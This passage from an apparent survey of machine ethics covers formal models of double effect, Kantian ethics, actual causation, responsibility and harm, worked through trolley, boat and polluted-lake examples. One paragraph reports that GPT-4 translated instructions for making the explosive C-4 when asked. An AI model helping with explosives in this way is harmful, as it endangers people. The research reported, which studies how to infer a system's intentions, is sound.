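In each row, the event in the middle column causes both the good result and the harm. Double effect still forbids the bombing, because a payout is not a proportionate reason for killing the passengers. But proportionality doesn't distinguish the switch from the push, since in both cases five people are saved and one person dies. They differ because the middle event in the push happens to the victim. A model needs a way to represent this difference, which variable names alone do not provide.

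### A logic of belief, obligation and intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent an agent's mind with a "deontic cognitive event calculus", which places the event calculus inside a modal logic. A modal logic has operators that apply to whole statements. For example, **K**(*a*, *t*, *φ*) means that agent *a* knows at time *t* that *φ* is true. Similar operators express belief (**B**), desire (**D**), intention (**I**) and obligation (**O**).

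They argue that ordinary logic cannot do this safely. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the killer is the knife's owner but not that the owner is Moe. Ordinary logic treats "Moe" and "the owner of the knife" as interchangeable, so the program would wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. Modal logic can block this substitution in statements about what someone knows. The same applies to "the pedestrian" and "Louis's uncle".

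They also deny that utilities alone are enough to work out intentions. Most people would love to win a million dollars but do not intend to, because they know they can't make it happen. This is a fair objection to inferring intentions only from utilities, but it does not refute Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which also uses probabilities and the available acts.

An act complies with their version of double effect if it meets these conditions, where *γ* is a threshold and *H* is how far ahead the program looks:

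| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| F1 | The program cannot prove that the act is forbidden. |
| F2 | The act's net utility up to *H* is greater than *γ*. |
| F3a | The program can prove that the agent intends at least one good effect. |
| F3b | The program cannot prove that the agent intends any bad effect. |
| F4 | The program can prove that no bad effect is a means to a good one. |

Under a further condition, F5, the agent must prefer not to be in a situation that calls for the act. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider this condition important but omit it because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) addresses that kind of reasoning to support a complete version of the doctrine.

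F4 requires a definition of "means". The program tests whether one effect is a means to a later one by deleting every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the earlier effect. If the later effect no longer follows, the earlier one was a means. (The printed formula subtracts the wrong set of statements, but the intended set is clear from the accompanying text.) In the bridge case, deleting the statements about the man leaves nothing to stop the train, so his death is a means. In the side-track case, deleting the statements about the person still leaves the train on the side track and the others safe, so that person's death is not a means.

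This test is harder to evade than a but-for test on the death, because deleting the man removes his death, his body and the collision, whichever of these the bystander needs. It also gives the usual verdicts on the loop case, both with and without a heavy object behind the man.

But the deletion test is too crude in other ways. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that if someone hits a window with a bat, deleting both the bat and the window also deletes the thing that breaks. Worse, a victim may have helped in some unrelated way. If the person on the side track had earlier repaired the switch, deleting them would leave the switch broken and the others dead, so the test would count that person's death as a means even though it contributed nothing to the rescue.

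The simulations use a small trolley problem with two people on the main track and a third person who is either on the side track or beside the bystander. Each death has a utility of −1 and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating the story without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating the story with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
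| Testing for means (F4) | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | complies | does not comply |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases combined. All three held for both the push and the switch, and only F4 differed between them. F4 contains no operator for belief or intention, so the simulations do not show that a program needs such operators to solve the trolley problem. The two-car example does need them, but it was not simulated.

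The modeller also supplies the intentions in this program, though less directly than in HERA. The description states that the agent ought to save the two people, and a rule of the logic converts an obligation that the agent believes it has into an intention. Nothing in the description could produce an intention to kill the third person, so F3b holds automatically. An agent with bad intentions would also pass if nobody had recorded them.

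F2 adds the utilities of the fluents that the act starts and subtracts those of the fluents that it ends. The two people on the main track are not yet dead when the bystander acts, so strictly speaking the act does not end their deaths. The totals are positive only on a reading where a death that the act prevents counts as one that it ends. The formula also counts each death once for every moment that it lasts. If *H* falls after the pushed man dies but before the train would have reached the others, the push looks purely harmful.

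Removing F4 gives something close to the "doctrine of triple effect", which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for cases such as the loop. It allows an agent to act because a harm will be useful, provided the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite philosophers and experiments that support the doctrine, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program treated the loop as a case that most people reject. But without F4, the push in the simulation would also comply, so the program would need a richer account of the agent's intentions before it could use Kamm's doctrine.

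### Self-sacrifice and self-defence

Ordinary double effect forbids a bystander from jumping in front of the train to save others, because the bystander's own death would be a means of saving them. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a version that allows the jump, because it permits a harm to be used as a means if the agent knows that the harm will affect only the agent. This version also judges the act by what the agent believes at the time, so the agent need only believe that the act is not forbidden and will do enough good.

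The exception requires knowledge about oneself, and knowing something about a person who happens to be oneself is not enough. Someone watching a security screen might know that only the person in the red coat will be hurt without realising that they are that person. That viewer has not chosen to sacrifice themselves. A logic for this version therefore needs a way to express "she believes that she herself will be hurt". The 2019 paper sketches a proof method for a simplified logic that cannot yet express this.

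*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the approach to guns that lock themselves. In one simulation, the program proves in under a second that an attacker's gun must lock, because people who are killed can't achieve any of their future goals. In the other, it takes three seconds to prove that a gun must not lock when firing it would kill the attacker and save four police officers. The approach still lacks F5.

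In cases of self-defence, the verdict can depend on how a means is defined. Under the 2017 test, deleting the attacker removes the threat to the officers, so his death is not a means of saving them. Under a counterfactual test that removes only his death, he would have gone on shooting, so his death is a means and the doctrine forbids killing him. The 2017 test gives the verdict that Aquinas wanted, but it would classify any aggressor's death as a side effect, even if the defender set out to kill.

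### People as means

The second formulation of Kant's basic moral principle, the categorical imperative, forbids using people merely as means and requires always treating them as ends too. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen add to a HERA model a set of goals for each act and a record of which people each act or consequence affects, and whether the effect on them is good or bad.

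They then define the two halves of the principle:

- An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person well and none affects them badly.
- An act treats a person as a means, on Reading 1, if something that the act causes affects that person and also causes one of the goals.
- On Reading 2, an act treats a person as a means if any of its direct consequences affects them.

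An act is permissible if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means. On Reading 1, the bystander may throw the switch because the death on the side track does not help to save anyone. On Reading 2, the bystander may not, because the act affects the person on the side track and none of its goals benefits that person. Reading 2 is close to the Kantian rule in the 2017 framework, which also forbade unintended effects on people. Lindner and Bentzen think Reading 1 is closer to what people normally mean by "using someone", but they leave the choice to the modeller.

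The record of who is affected solves the problem with the push. A modeller can represent the collision and the death separately and record that the collision affects the man. Because the collision causes the five to survive, the push treats him as a means, and saving the five does not benefit him. Reading 1 therefore forbids the push even if the bystander does not need him to die. But if the modeller recorded only the death as affecting him, Reading 1 would permit the push.

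The principle can forbid acts that harm nobody. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will make Celia happy. Everyone benefits, but the principle forbids the gift because Bob uses Alice as a means without having her happiness as a goal. The gift becomes permissible if her happiness is also one of his goals. Lindner and Bentzen accept that this is demanding, because a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among their goals. In other cases, the principle is more lenient than double effect. It allows a person to have a leg amputated to save their own life because the person benefits from the goal, even though the amputation is a harm and a means.

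That leniency creates a loophole, because the definition doesn't depend on how large the benefit is relative to the harm. If the bystander pushes the man partly so that people will remember the man as a hero, one of the bystander's goals affects the man well and none affects him badly. He therefore counts as an end, and the push is permissible. Kant is unlikely to have agreed that a heroic reputation makes up for being pushed under a train.

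The basic rule also handles omissions badly. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks past, he isn't using her for anything, so the rule permits him to walk past. Lindner and Bentzen add a second rule, which requires the agent to choose, from the permissible acts, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob then has to rescue her. They found no satisfactory way to represent another of Kant's examples, a person who wastes a talent, because laziness and hard work both benefit that person.

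### Acting on a rule for everyone

Under Kant's first formulation, people should act only on principles they could will to become universal laws. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) objects that Lindner and Bentzen rely on a subjective notion of who is "affected", and formalises the first formulation instead. The input is a maxim, a principle of the form "I will do this act for this purpose". The program models a world in which everyone with that purpose does the same act. If the act would no longer achieve its purpose in that world, the maxim is impermissible.

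Olson's main example is a traveller, Karli, who promises to repay her friend Jan but does not mean to. The universal law is that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone. The proof uses three background facts:

1. Somebody else also wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it.
3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

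The other person makes a false promise in the imagined world. Nobody there believes promises to repay (by the third fact), so a promise no longer gets anyone money (by the second). Karli wills that her promise will get her the money when she acts on her maxim, but willing this world means willing that it will not. The logic does not allow an agent to will both a thing and its opposite, so the program derives a contradiction and forbids the false promise.

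The proof assumes very little about causation. Olson's only rule for `Causes` is that if doing *A* causes *P*, then *P* is true whenever someone does *A*. Olson deliberately kept the rule weak and plans to replace it with a fuller account. With this rule, the program can use causal claims but cannot determine when one is true. The other programs work out an act's consequences, but in this one someone has to supply the crucial facts about promises and lending.

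The third fact is also false in the real world, where lenders keep trusting people despite the occasional cheat. If a programmer added the fact that one person once made a false promise, the program would derive that no promise to repay can get anyone money. It would then find the same contradiction in an honest borrower's maxim and forbid that too. Olson recognises that promising can survive some cheating and that the logic would need words such as "most" and "few" to express this.

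The method does well on some cases that simple bans on harm get wrong. Murdering a rival for a job fails the test, because if everyone did so, the murderer would be murdered in turn and could not keep the job. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save their life passes, because surgery would still work if every surgeon did it. But pushing a man in front of the train to save five people also seems to pass, because the train would still stop if everyone who wanted to save five people did the same.

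A rule against intended harm would also be hard to add to Olson's logic, because under one of its existing rules, an agent who wills something also wills everything that follows from it. If the description implies that the person on the side track will die once the bystander throws the switch, a bystander who wills throwing the switch also wills the death. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) makes the general point that a logic with this property cannot distinguish intended consequences from unintended side effects.

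Redescription is a problem here too. Olson's logic applies to whatever maxim it is given, and Olson notes that it might permit Karli to murder Jan if her maxim described the act as destroying a collection of cells. Choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement, so this approach reduces how much moral judgement people must build in but may not eliminate it.

### What it costs to model a mind

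Richer accounts of intention need more computation. Applying Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires finding a set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act, then checking that no smaller set would do. They conjecture that in general this is as hard as problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP-complete problems. With 20 outcome variables, there are over a million sets to consider. If the modeller assumes that nobody acts for more than three reasons at once, 1,350 remain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a small limit like this is realistic.

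Govindarajulu and Bringsjord face a more basic limit because their logic includes first-order logic, for which no procedure can always determine whether a statement follows from a set of premises. This affects F1 and F3b in particular, because they require the program to establish that it *cannot* prove something. A search that has found no proof after an hour might find one later. In practice a programmer has to set a time limit, and the program would then miss any bad intention that takes too long to prove.

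To keep the search fast, their theorem prover uses a method called shadowing, which replaces each statement about someone's mind with a plain symbol and passes the result to a standard prover for first-order logic. If the standard prover fails, their prover applies the rules for belief and obligation, adds whatever follows and tries again. The symbols prevent the mistake about Moe and the knife because the standard prover has no access to the names in the statements they replace. The short running times come from descriptions with fewer than 40 statements, so they are little evidence of how the method would perform in a household or on a road.

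The larger difficulty is finding out what the agent intends. Some programs store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls it straightforward to determine whether such a program acted with a given intention. Systems that learn from data usually have no such record, and asking one what it intends would mean trusting its answer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require access to at least a system's intentions and prohibitions, and say that nobody can verify a complete black box in this way.

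Ward and colleagues try to infer intentions from behaviour instead. By their test, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed. They apply this to earlier experiments with a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. A version trained with coins in many places did change course.

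The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when Ward and colleagues asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. It more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look dangerous, but taken at face value, the result means that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

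## Who caused the harm when several causes were enough

To apply the rules against intending a harm and against using it as a means, a program must first establish which harms the act caused. This is hard when something else would have produced the same harm. Sarmiento and colleagues follow Richard Wright, the legal scholar behind the NESS test, in dividing these overdetermined harms into cases of preemption and duplication. In preemption, one sufficient factor takes effect first and forestalls the other, while in duplication both take effect together. Harms in cases of pollution, suicide and economic loss are often overdetermined, and Sarmiento and colleagues argue that earlier programs in machine ethics could not handle such cases.

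### A man who would have drowned anyway

Under HERA's but-for test, the crew who throw the biggest man off the overloaded boat do not cause his death, because he would have drowned anyway when it sank. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge more elaborate definitions of cause in a footnote but set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes. This is reasonable with their utilities, −1 for his death and 3 for the survival of the other three, because double effect gives the same verdict whether or not the crew count as causing his death.

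The definition matters if the man's death has a utility of −4 and everything else in Lindner and colleagues' model stays the same. They did not publish this variant, but it follows from their equations and formula.

| | What the throw causes | Balance | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The throw did not cause his death | three people survive | 3 | permitted |
| The throw caused his death | three people survive, one dies | 3 − 4 = −1 | forbidden |

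The other conditions hold either way, so the verdict depends entirely on what "cause" means.

Neither verdict is obviously better. Most people would say that someone who throws a man into the sea, where he drowns, has caused his death. But if the crew obey the second verdict, he drowns anyway, and so do the other three. HERA's utilitarian principle still permits the throw, with a total of −1 against −7, and so does its Pareto principle. This suggests leaving the death out gives the right answer here, though perhaps for the wrong reason. The next case shows what goes wrong if a program always leaves such harms out.

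### Two factories and a lake

Sarmiento and colleagues describe a village that takes its drinking water from a river fed by a lake. The village's treatment plant works only while pollution in the lake is below a threshold. Two factories discharge waste water into the lake. One makes internet-connected speakers, and the other makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally cleans its waste first, but its cleaning equipment has broken down. Either factory's waste alone is enough to leave the village without drinking water. In one version of the story, the speaker factory starts production a few hours before the medicine factory, and in the other they start at the same moment.

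If either the speaker factory or the medicine factory had stayed shut, the other's waste would still have cut off the water. By the but-for test, then, neither factory caused the harm in either version.

The story comes without utilities, so suppose that losing the water is worth −10, the medicines 5 and the jobs at the speaker factory 2. A program that combined double effect with the but-for test would not count the lost water against either factory, because the other factory's pollution would have been enough to cause the loss. It would give the medicine factory a balance of 5 and the speaker factory a balance of 2, and would let both start production. If only one factory were on the lake, the balance would be −5 for the medicine factory or −8 for the speaker factory, and the program would stop it.

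### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the idea behind the but-for test but allow some other facts to be held fixed while the supposed cause changes. They published a first version in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern then proposed a third in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, state it as three conditions. A set of facts *X* is an actual cause of an outcome if:

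1. *X* and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a set *W* of other variables such that, if we hold *W* at its actual values and change *X*, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. No smaller part of *X* would satisfy the first two conditions.

When *W* is empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test.

On the boat, the man dies if the crew throw him or the ship sinks. The ship did not sink, so we can hold `ship_sinks` at false and set `throw` to false. The man then survives, which makes the throw an actual cause of his death. The utility is −4, so double effect now forbids the throw.

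When the factories start together, a single equation describes the harm:

```
no_water := speakers ∨ (medicines ∧ cleaner_broken)
```

Changing `speakers` and `medicines` together restores the water, but changing `speakers` alone does not, whatever else we hold at its actual value. The two decisions are therefore one cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this version. If the double effect rule covers only what one factory's action causes by itself, replacing the but-for test with Halpern's 2015 definition changes nothing, and both factories still pass. The two older versions avoid this problem because, as Halpern proved, any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both of them.

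Kerkhove and colleagues show that a group's choices together cause an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy for avoiding it, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. Neither factory could have saved the water alone, but together they could have saved it by staying shut.

The equation does not mention time, so it gives the same answer when the speaker factory starts first. To represent the order, a modeller has to add variables for whose waste pushed the lake over the threshold:

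```
speakers_foul  := speakers
medicines_foul := medicines ∧ cleaner_broken ∧ ¬speakers_foul
no_water       := speakers_foul ∨ medicines_foul
```

In the actual story, `medicines_foul` is false because the speaker factory acted first. If we hold it at false and set `speakers` to false, the village has water. The speaker factory's decision is now a cause by itself, and the medicine factory's decision is not part of any cause.

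That is the answer most people would give, but Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, think that adding such variables comes close to cheating. The term `¬speakers_foul` already encodes which factory forestalled the other, so the definition naturally gives the same answer. They also doubt that the method extends to longer stories. When each competing cause is a series of actions and the two series overlap, it is unclear how many variables to add or what their equations should be.

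*Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) raises a related complaint about the story of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Most models include in their equations that Suzy's rock arrives first, so the modeller has to write a new model if Billy's rock arrives first or Suzy throws too weakly to break the bottle, even though the physics hasn't changed. The paper's language, which builds on answer set programming, keeps the general law about throws separate from the facts of the story. One of those facts is that Suzy's throw time plus her rock's flight time is less than the same sum for Billy. Reversing that inequality is enough to make Billy the cause.

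Sarmiento and colleagues object to the definition itself. Holding `ship_sinks` at false while the man stays aboard describes an overloaded boat that floats, which the equations rule out. Halpern conceded in a talk that fixing a variable this way is "sort of violating the way the world works", but said the other definitions he tried did not work out. Sarmiento and colleagues add that versions of the definition differ over which facts one may hold fixed. They regard that choice as a matter of policy, which has no place in a factual inquiry.

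No choice of *W* can solve some cases. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a politician's coffee, but an assassin has already decided not to poison it. The politician survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and this equation has the same form as the one for two simultaneous polluters. The antidote therefore counts as part of the cause of the politician's survival, although there was never any danger. A program that weighed good effects against bad ones would credit the bodyguard with a rescue. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation must involve more than the equations, and adds a theory of what is normal, which someone has to supply to the program. The test for causation may then use only situations at least as normal as the real one. Poisoned coffee is less normal than unpoisoned coffee, so the program may not use it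 to show that the antidote made a difference.

### The NESS test, step by step

Wright devised the NESS test because the but-for test fails in court. Under his test, a cause must be a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, but the outcome might still have happened without it. He also separated three questions that lawyers tend to treat as one: whether the defendant's conduct was of a kind that can make someone liable, whether it contributed to the injury, and whether other causes reduce or remove the liability. He held that only the second is purely factual. Sarmiento and colleagues want a program to answer the second question first and leave the other two to moral rules.

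They describe the lake with four events.

| Event | Kind | Occurs when | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| make speakers | action | the agent chooses | jobs; speaker waste |
| make medicines | action | the agent chooses | medicines; medicine waste |
| discharge | automatic | there is speaker waste, or there is medicine waste and the cleaning equipment is broken | pollution above the threshold |
| fault | automatic | pollution is above the threshold | the village has no water |

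If both factories start at moment 0, the discharge occurs at moment 1 and the fault at moment 2, and the village has no water at moment 3. To find the causes, their 2022 definition works backwards:

1. Take the fact to be explained and find a smallest set of actual facts that guarantees it. If it is an "or" statement, each alternative that holds gives a separate set.
2. For each fact in the set, go back to the moment when it last became true and check that it has stayed true since.
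3. Find the events at that moment whose actual effects made it true, leaving out any that were not needed. These are the *direct NESS-causes*. If the fact was true from the start, a placeholder event stands for whatever happened before the story began.
4. If a direct cause is an automatic event, treat the condition that triggered it as a new fact to be explained, and repeat. Stop at an agent's action, because the agent's choice ends the chain.

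Everything found this way is a NESS-cause of the original fact. An actual cause of an automatic event is a NESS-cause of the condition that triggered the event.

The village's lack of water traces back to the fault, then the pollution, then the discharge. The condition for the discharge contains an "or", and both alternatives hold. One traces back to the speaker factory's decision, and the other to the medicine factory's decision and the broken equipment. Both factories therefore caused the harm, and with the utilities above, double effect forbids both from starting.

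When the speaker factory starts first, the pollution is already above the threshold by the time the medicine factory's waste reaches the lake. The second discharge has no actual effect, so no causal chain connects the medicine factory to the harm. This result depends on recording pollution only as above or below the threshold. In the story, the second discharge doubles the pollution. If the lake therefore took twice as long to clear, a fuller description would make the medicine factory a cause of the later days without water.

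On the boat, the throw puts the man in the water, where he drowns. The ship never sinks, so its sinking cannot belong to any set of actual conditions, and the throw is a NESS-cause of his death. But the definition does not count the throw as a cause of the other three surviving. They were alive at the start and nothing ended that, so the causal chain for their survival leads to the initial state instead. Sarmiento and colleagues leave prevention for later work. A program that used their definition alone would reach a balance of −4, and would forbid the throw even if the death had HERA's original value of −1. It would need a separate rule for prevention, such as the one in the programs of Berreby and colleagues, to reach 3 − 4 = −1.

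Sarmiento and colleagues translated the definition into answer set programming and proved that the translation is sound and complete. Soundness means that every cause the program reports is a cause under the definition, and completeness means that the program reports every such cause. They proved this separately for direct NESS-causes, for NESS-causes in general and for the actual causes of events. The theorems apply to conditions written as a list of alternatives, with no redundant ones. For such conditions, a user who gets a surprising answer can rule out a mistake in the translation, so any fault must lie in the definition or in the description of the lake.

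| Did this cause the harm? | But-for | Halpern and Pearl (2015 version) | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing the man overboard | no | yes | yes |
| Speaker factory, starting first | no | yes, with the extra variables | yes |
| Medicine factory, starting second | no | no, with the extra variables | no |
| Speaker factory, starting together | no | part of a cause | yes |
| Medicine factory, starting together | no | part of a cause | yes |

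The last two columns are similar because, as Halpern shows, his definition modelled on the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition under certain conditions. These conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had discussed. Pearl accepts that the NESS test captures a basic intuition about causes, but critics of Wright doubt that ordinary logic can express "sufficient" and "necessary" as the test requires. For someone building a moral program, the larger difference is between these two definitions and the but-for test.

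### Four tests for grading responsibility

Neither definition solves the problem of the boat. Both count the man's death against the crew, and the program then tells them to let four people drown. The counterfactual tests that Berreby and colleagues added in 2018 offer a way out. Once the program has traced a chain of events to an outcome, four tests measure how much the agent's choice mattered:

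- *Counterfactual validity*: if the agent had chosen differently and everyone else had acted the same, would the outcome have been absent? A man whom a state refuses asylum kills himself. The link is valid if he would not have done so with asylum, and invalid if he would have done it anyway.
- *Cruciality*: was this the only choice that could have led to the outcome? If only a doctor could have noticed that a patient had started using drugs, the doctor's failure is crucial. If any relative could have noticed, it is not.
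- *Extrinsic necessity*: without this choice, would the outcome have been unavoidable whatever anyone did? Someone pockets money from the floor and says that another passer-by would have taken it.
- *Elicited necessity*: did this choice make the outcome unavoidable? A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen, and a fire starts. It would be different if the cook expected a baker on the next shift to turn the oven off.

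Extrinsic necessity tends to reduce responsibility, and the other three tend to increase it. The four are not independent. For example, a crucial choice is always counterfactually valid, and an extrinsically necessary outcome never is.

A rescue example from Berreby and colleagues shows why they separate the first two tests. Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, moves the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. Had Paul not called, the driver would have recovered only partly, so the call is counterfactually valid. But it is not crucial, because Paul could still have brought about a full recovery by giving the driver muscle rehabilitation. The first aid is crucial, since the driver would have died without it. To check whether an action is crucial, the program has to generate every combination of choices that could follow, whereas the first test needs only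 one rerun.

On the boat, the throw is part of a chain that ends in the man's death. But the death was extrinsically necessary, because the boat would otherwise have sunk and drowned him. Berreby and colleagues do not say how the tests should affect a verdict. If a modeller leaves extrinsically necessary harms out of the double-effect balance, the balance on the boat goes back to 3, and the crew is allowed to save the three.

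The same rule does not excuse the speaker factory when it starts first. The village would have lost its water anyway, but only because the medicine factory also chose to start production, when it could have chosen not to. So the loss was not extrinsically necessary, and the speaker factory's balance stays at 2 − 10 = −8. The rule seems to give the right result in both cases, which no single definition of cause did.

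The answer depends, though, on which events the modeller treats as choices. If a timer started the medicine factory, production would be an automatic event, the loss would be extrinsically necessary and the speaker factory would be excused. Berreby and colleagues' own example has this problem, because the other passer-by could decide to leave the money alone. The loss of the money therefore meets the formal definition of extrinsic necessity only if the program treats that person as an automaton. The first test would not excuse the person who took the money either, because in a rerun nobody performs an action that has only just become possible. This may be an advantage for moral purposes. Berreby and colleagues mention a gangster who says another member of the gang would have committed the murder, and they think it right to condemn him anyway.

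### Sharing responsibility among many

Berreby and colleagues' tests give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a number. If something is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

*1 / (k + 1)*

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on it.

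Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted the other way, the result would have been 6 to 5 and any one of the other six could have reversed it. So *k* = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. When the actual result is 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side could have reversed it alone, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1.

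These degrees add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, not to a fixed total, so a program that multiplied a harm by each person's degree and added up the results would count the harm more than once. When the two factories start together, each has a degree of 1/2, because the outcome depends on either one if the other stays shut. If the program counted only half of the −10 against each factory, the medicine factory would have a balance of 5 − 5 = 0 and the speaker factory 2 − 5 = −3. Double effect would still forbid both, though the medicine factory only narrowly. With ten polluters, each sufficient to cause the harm, only a tenth of it would count against the medicine factory, which would pass easily, and with enough polluters almost any contribution would be permissible.

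The measure also works better for duplication than for preemption, because it reflects how many others contributed to the harm but not how many would have caused it otherwise. On the boat, the man's death depends on the throw if we hold `ship_sinks` at its actual value. No fact has to change, so *k* = 0 and the crew are fully responsible for the death. The speaker factory is also fully responsible when it starts first.

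Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame is the more useful measure for a program that has to judge an act before anyone knows the outcome.

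### Harm as a loss against a default

A different response is to change what counts as a harm. The double-effect balance adds up the utilities of whatever the act causes, regardless of whether the man on the boat would otherwise have lived or died. Two papers from 2022 compare the outcome with a default instead.

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual Harm*, choose a default action and measure how much better off the person would have been under it. They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of those who get no treatment. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80 out of 100 patients alive, so a program that counted only survivors would rank them equally. But the first treatment kills nobody, while about half of the 20 people killed by the second would have recovered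 without treatment, so the second harms about 10 in 100. A program that subtracts a penalty for harm from the expected utility will therefore choose the first treatment.

If the default on the boat is to leave the man aboard, throwing him overboard does not harm him, and the crew may save the others. But in its basic form the measure is still a but-for test, so it brings back the problem of the lake. If the default for each factory is to stay shut, the village would still lose its water if only one of them had stayed shut, so by this measure neither factory has harmed anyone.

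*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, combines a default utility with a version of the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation. Roughly, an act harms a person if it causes them to have an outcome worse than the default rather than a better one. The default deals with a well-known puzzle in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so a plain comparison of outcomes implies that Batman harmed him. If the default is that people do not receive golf clubs, Robin is no worse off than the default, so Batman did not harm him.

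Because the definition relies on actual causes, neither factory can use the other as an excuse. Their joint decision left the village below any sensible default. For the man on the boat, the verdict depends on the default value that the modeller picks. The crew harmed him if the default is that he lives, but not if it is what a passenger on a sinking boat can expect. Both answers are defensible, and the choice between them is a moral one.

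### Causes in a history of actions

Researchers who use the situation calculus start from an ordered list of the actions that happened and ask which of them brought about the outcome. Under Batusov and Soutchanski's 2018 definition, the causes are the action that made the outcome true for good and any earlier actions that made that one possible or effective. In the lake example, this makes the speaker factory the cause when it starts first. The definition does not cover factories that start together, because the list allows only one action at a time.

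Sarmiento and colleagues criticise this definition with an example based on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people thought they were giving electric shocks. A man sits in a circuit with a power source and three switches, and current flows if the power is on and any switch is closed. At first only switch 1 is closed and the power is off. Someone opens switch 1 while someone else closes switch 2. Then a third person closes switch 3 while a fourth turns on the power. By Sarmiento and colleagues' reading, Batusov and Soutchanski's definition makes the original closing of switch 1 a cause of the shock, although that switch was open when the current flowed, and counts closing switch 2 only as maintaining the effect. Under the NESS definition, the causes are closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power. Sarmiento and colleagues considered leaving out switch 3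 because switch 2 was closed first, but decided that the order might reduce the third person's responsibility without affecting what caused the shock.

Liu and Belle's 2025 definition is meant to be simpler and explicitly counterfactual. To apply it, one deletes the opening part of the list, up to some action, then goes through the remaining actions in order, skipping any that are no longer possible. The cause is the shortest opening part whose deletion removes the outcome, provided that the outcome held from the end of that part onward. Liu and Belle show that someone who can look up the result of any sequence of actions needs only about *n* log *n* steps to find the cause in a list of *n* actions.

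The drawback of this simplicity is that, as Liu and Belle say, their definition disregards the order of competing events. Suppose a robot picks up object C and then object D, and the outcome to explain is that it holds at least one of them. The cause is picking up C under Batusov and Soutchanski's definition, but both actions together under Liu and Belle's, because deleting the first would still leave the robot holding D. Similarly, the two factories are jointly the cause even when the speaker factory starts hours earlier, which Liu and Belle acknowledge may seem counterintuitive. In a longer example, a robot breaks C by dropping it, then picks up D, makes it brittle and drops it too. The cause of something being broken is picking up C, dropping it and picking up D, because the robot could not have gone on to break D without picking it up.

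A cause must also start at the beginning of the list, so it includes everything that happened before the decisive action. If the robot had picked up D before it picked up and dropped C, picking up D would be part of the cause of C's breaking. A program that assigned blame by this definition would blame people merely for acting before the decisive action.

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) adds quantities that change continuously. In its example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A pipe bursts after 5 seconds, the cooling system fails after 15, and someone measures the radiation at 20. The core heats up by 35 degrees a second with only the burst pipe, by 55 with only the cooling failure and by 100 with both. It reaches 300 degrees at 15 seconds and 1,000 at 22. The last action before the core reached 1,000 degrees was measuring the radiation,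 which had no effect on the temperature. Under the paper's definition, the primary cause is the action that brought about the conditions under which the core reached 1,000 degrees, which was the failure of the cooling system.

The paper checks this with a modified but-for test. The test replaces the primary cause with an action that does nothing. If another action then becomes the primary cause, the test replaces that too, and so on until none remains. The outcome should then not occur, unless the later actions have become impossible or the conditions for the outcome existed from the start. At the plant, one replacement is enough. With only the burst pipe, the core is at 685 degrees after 26 seconds. On the lake, the test would remove the speaker factory and then the medicine factory, and the village would have its water.

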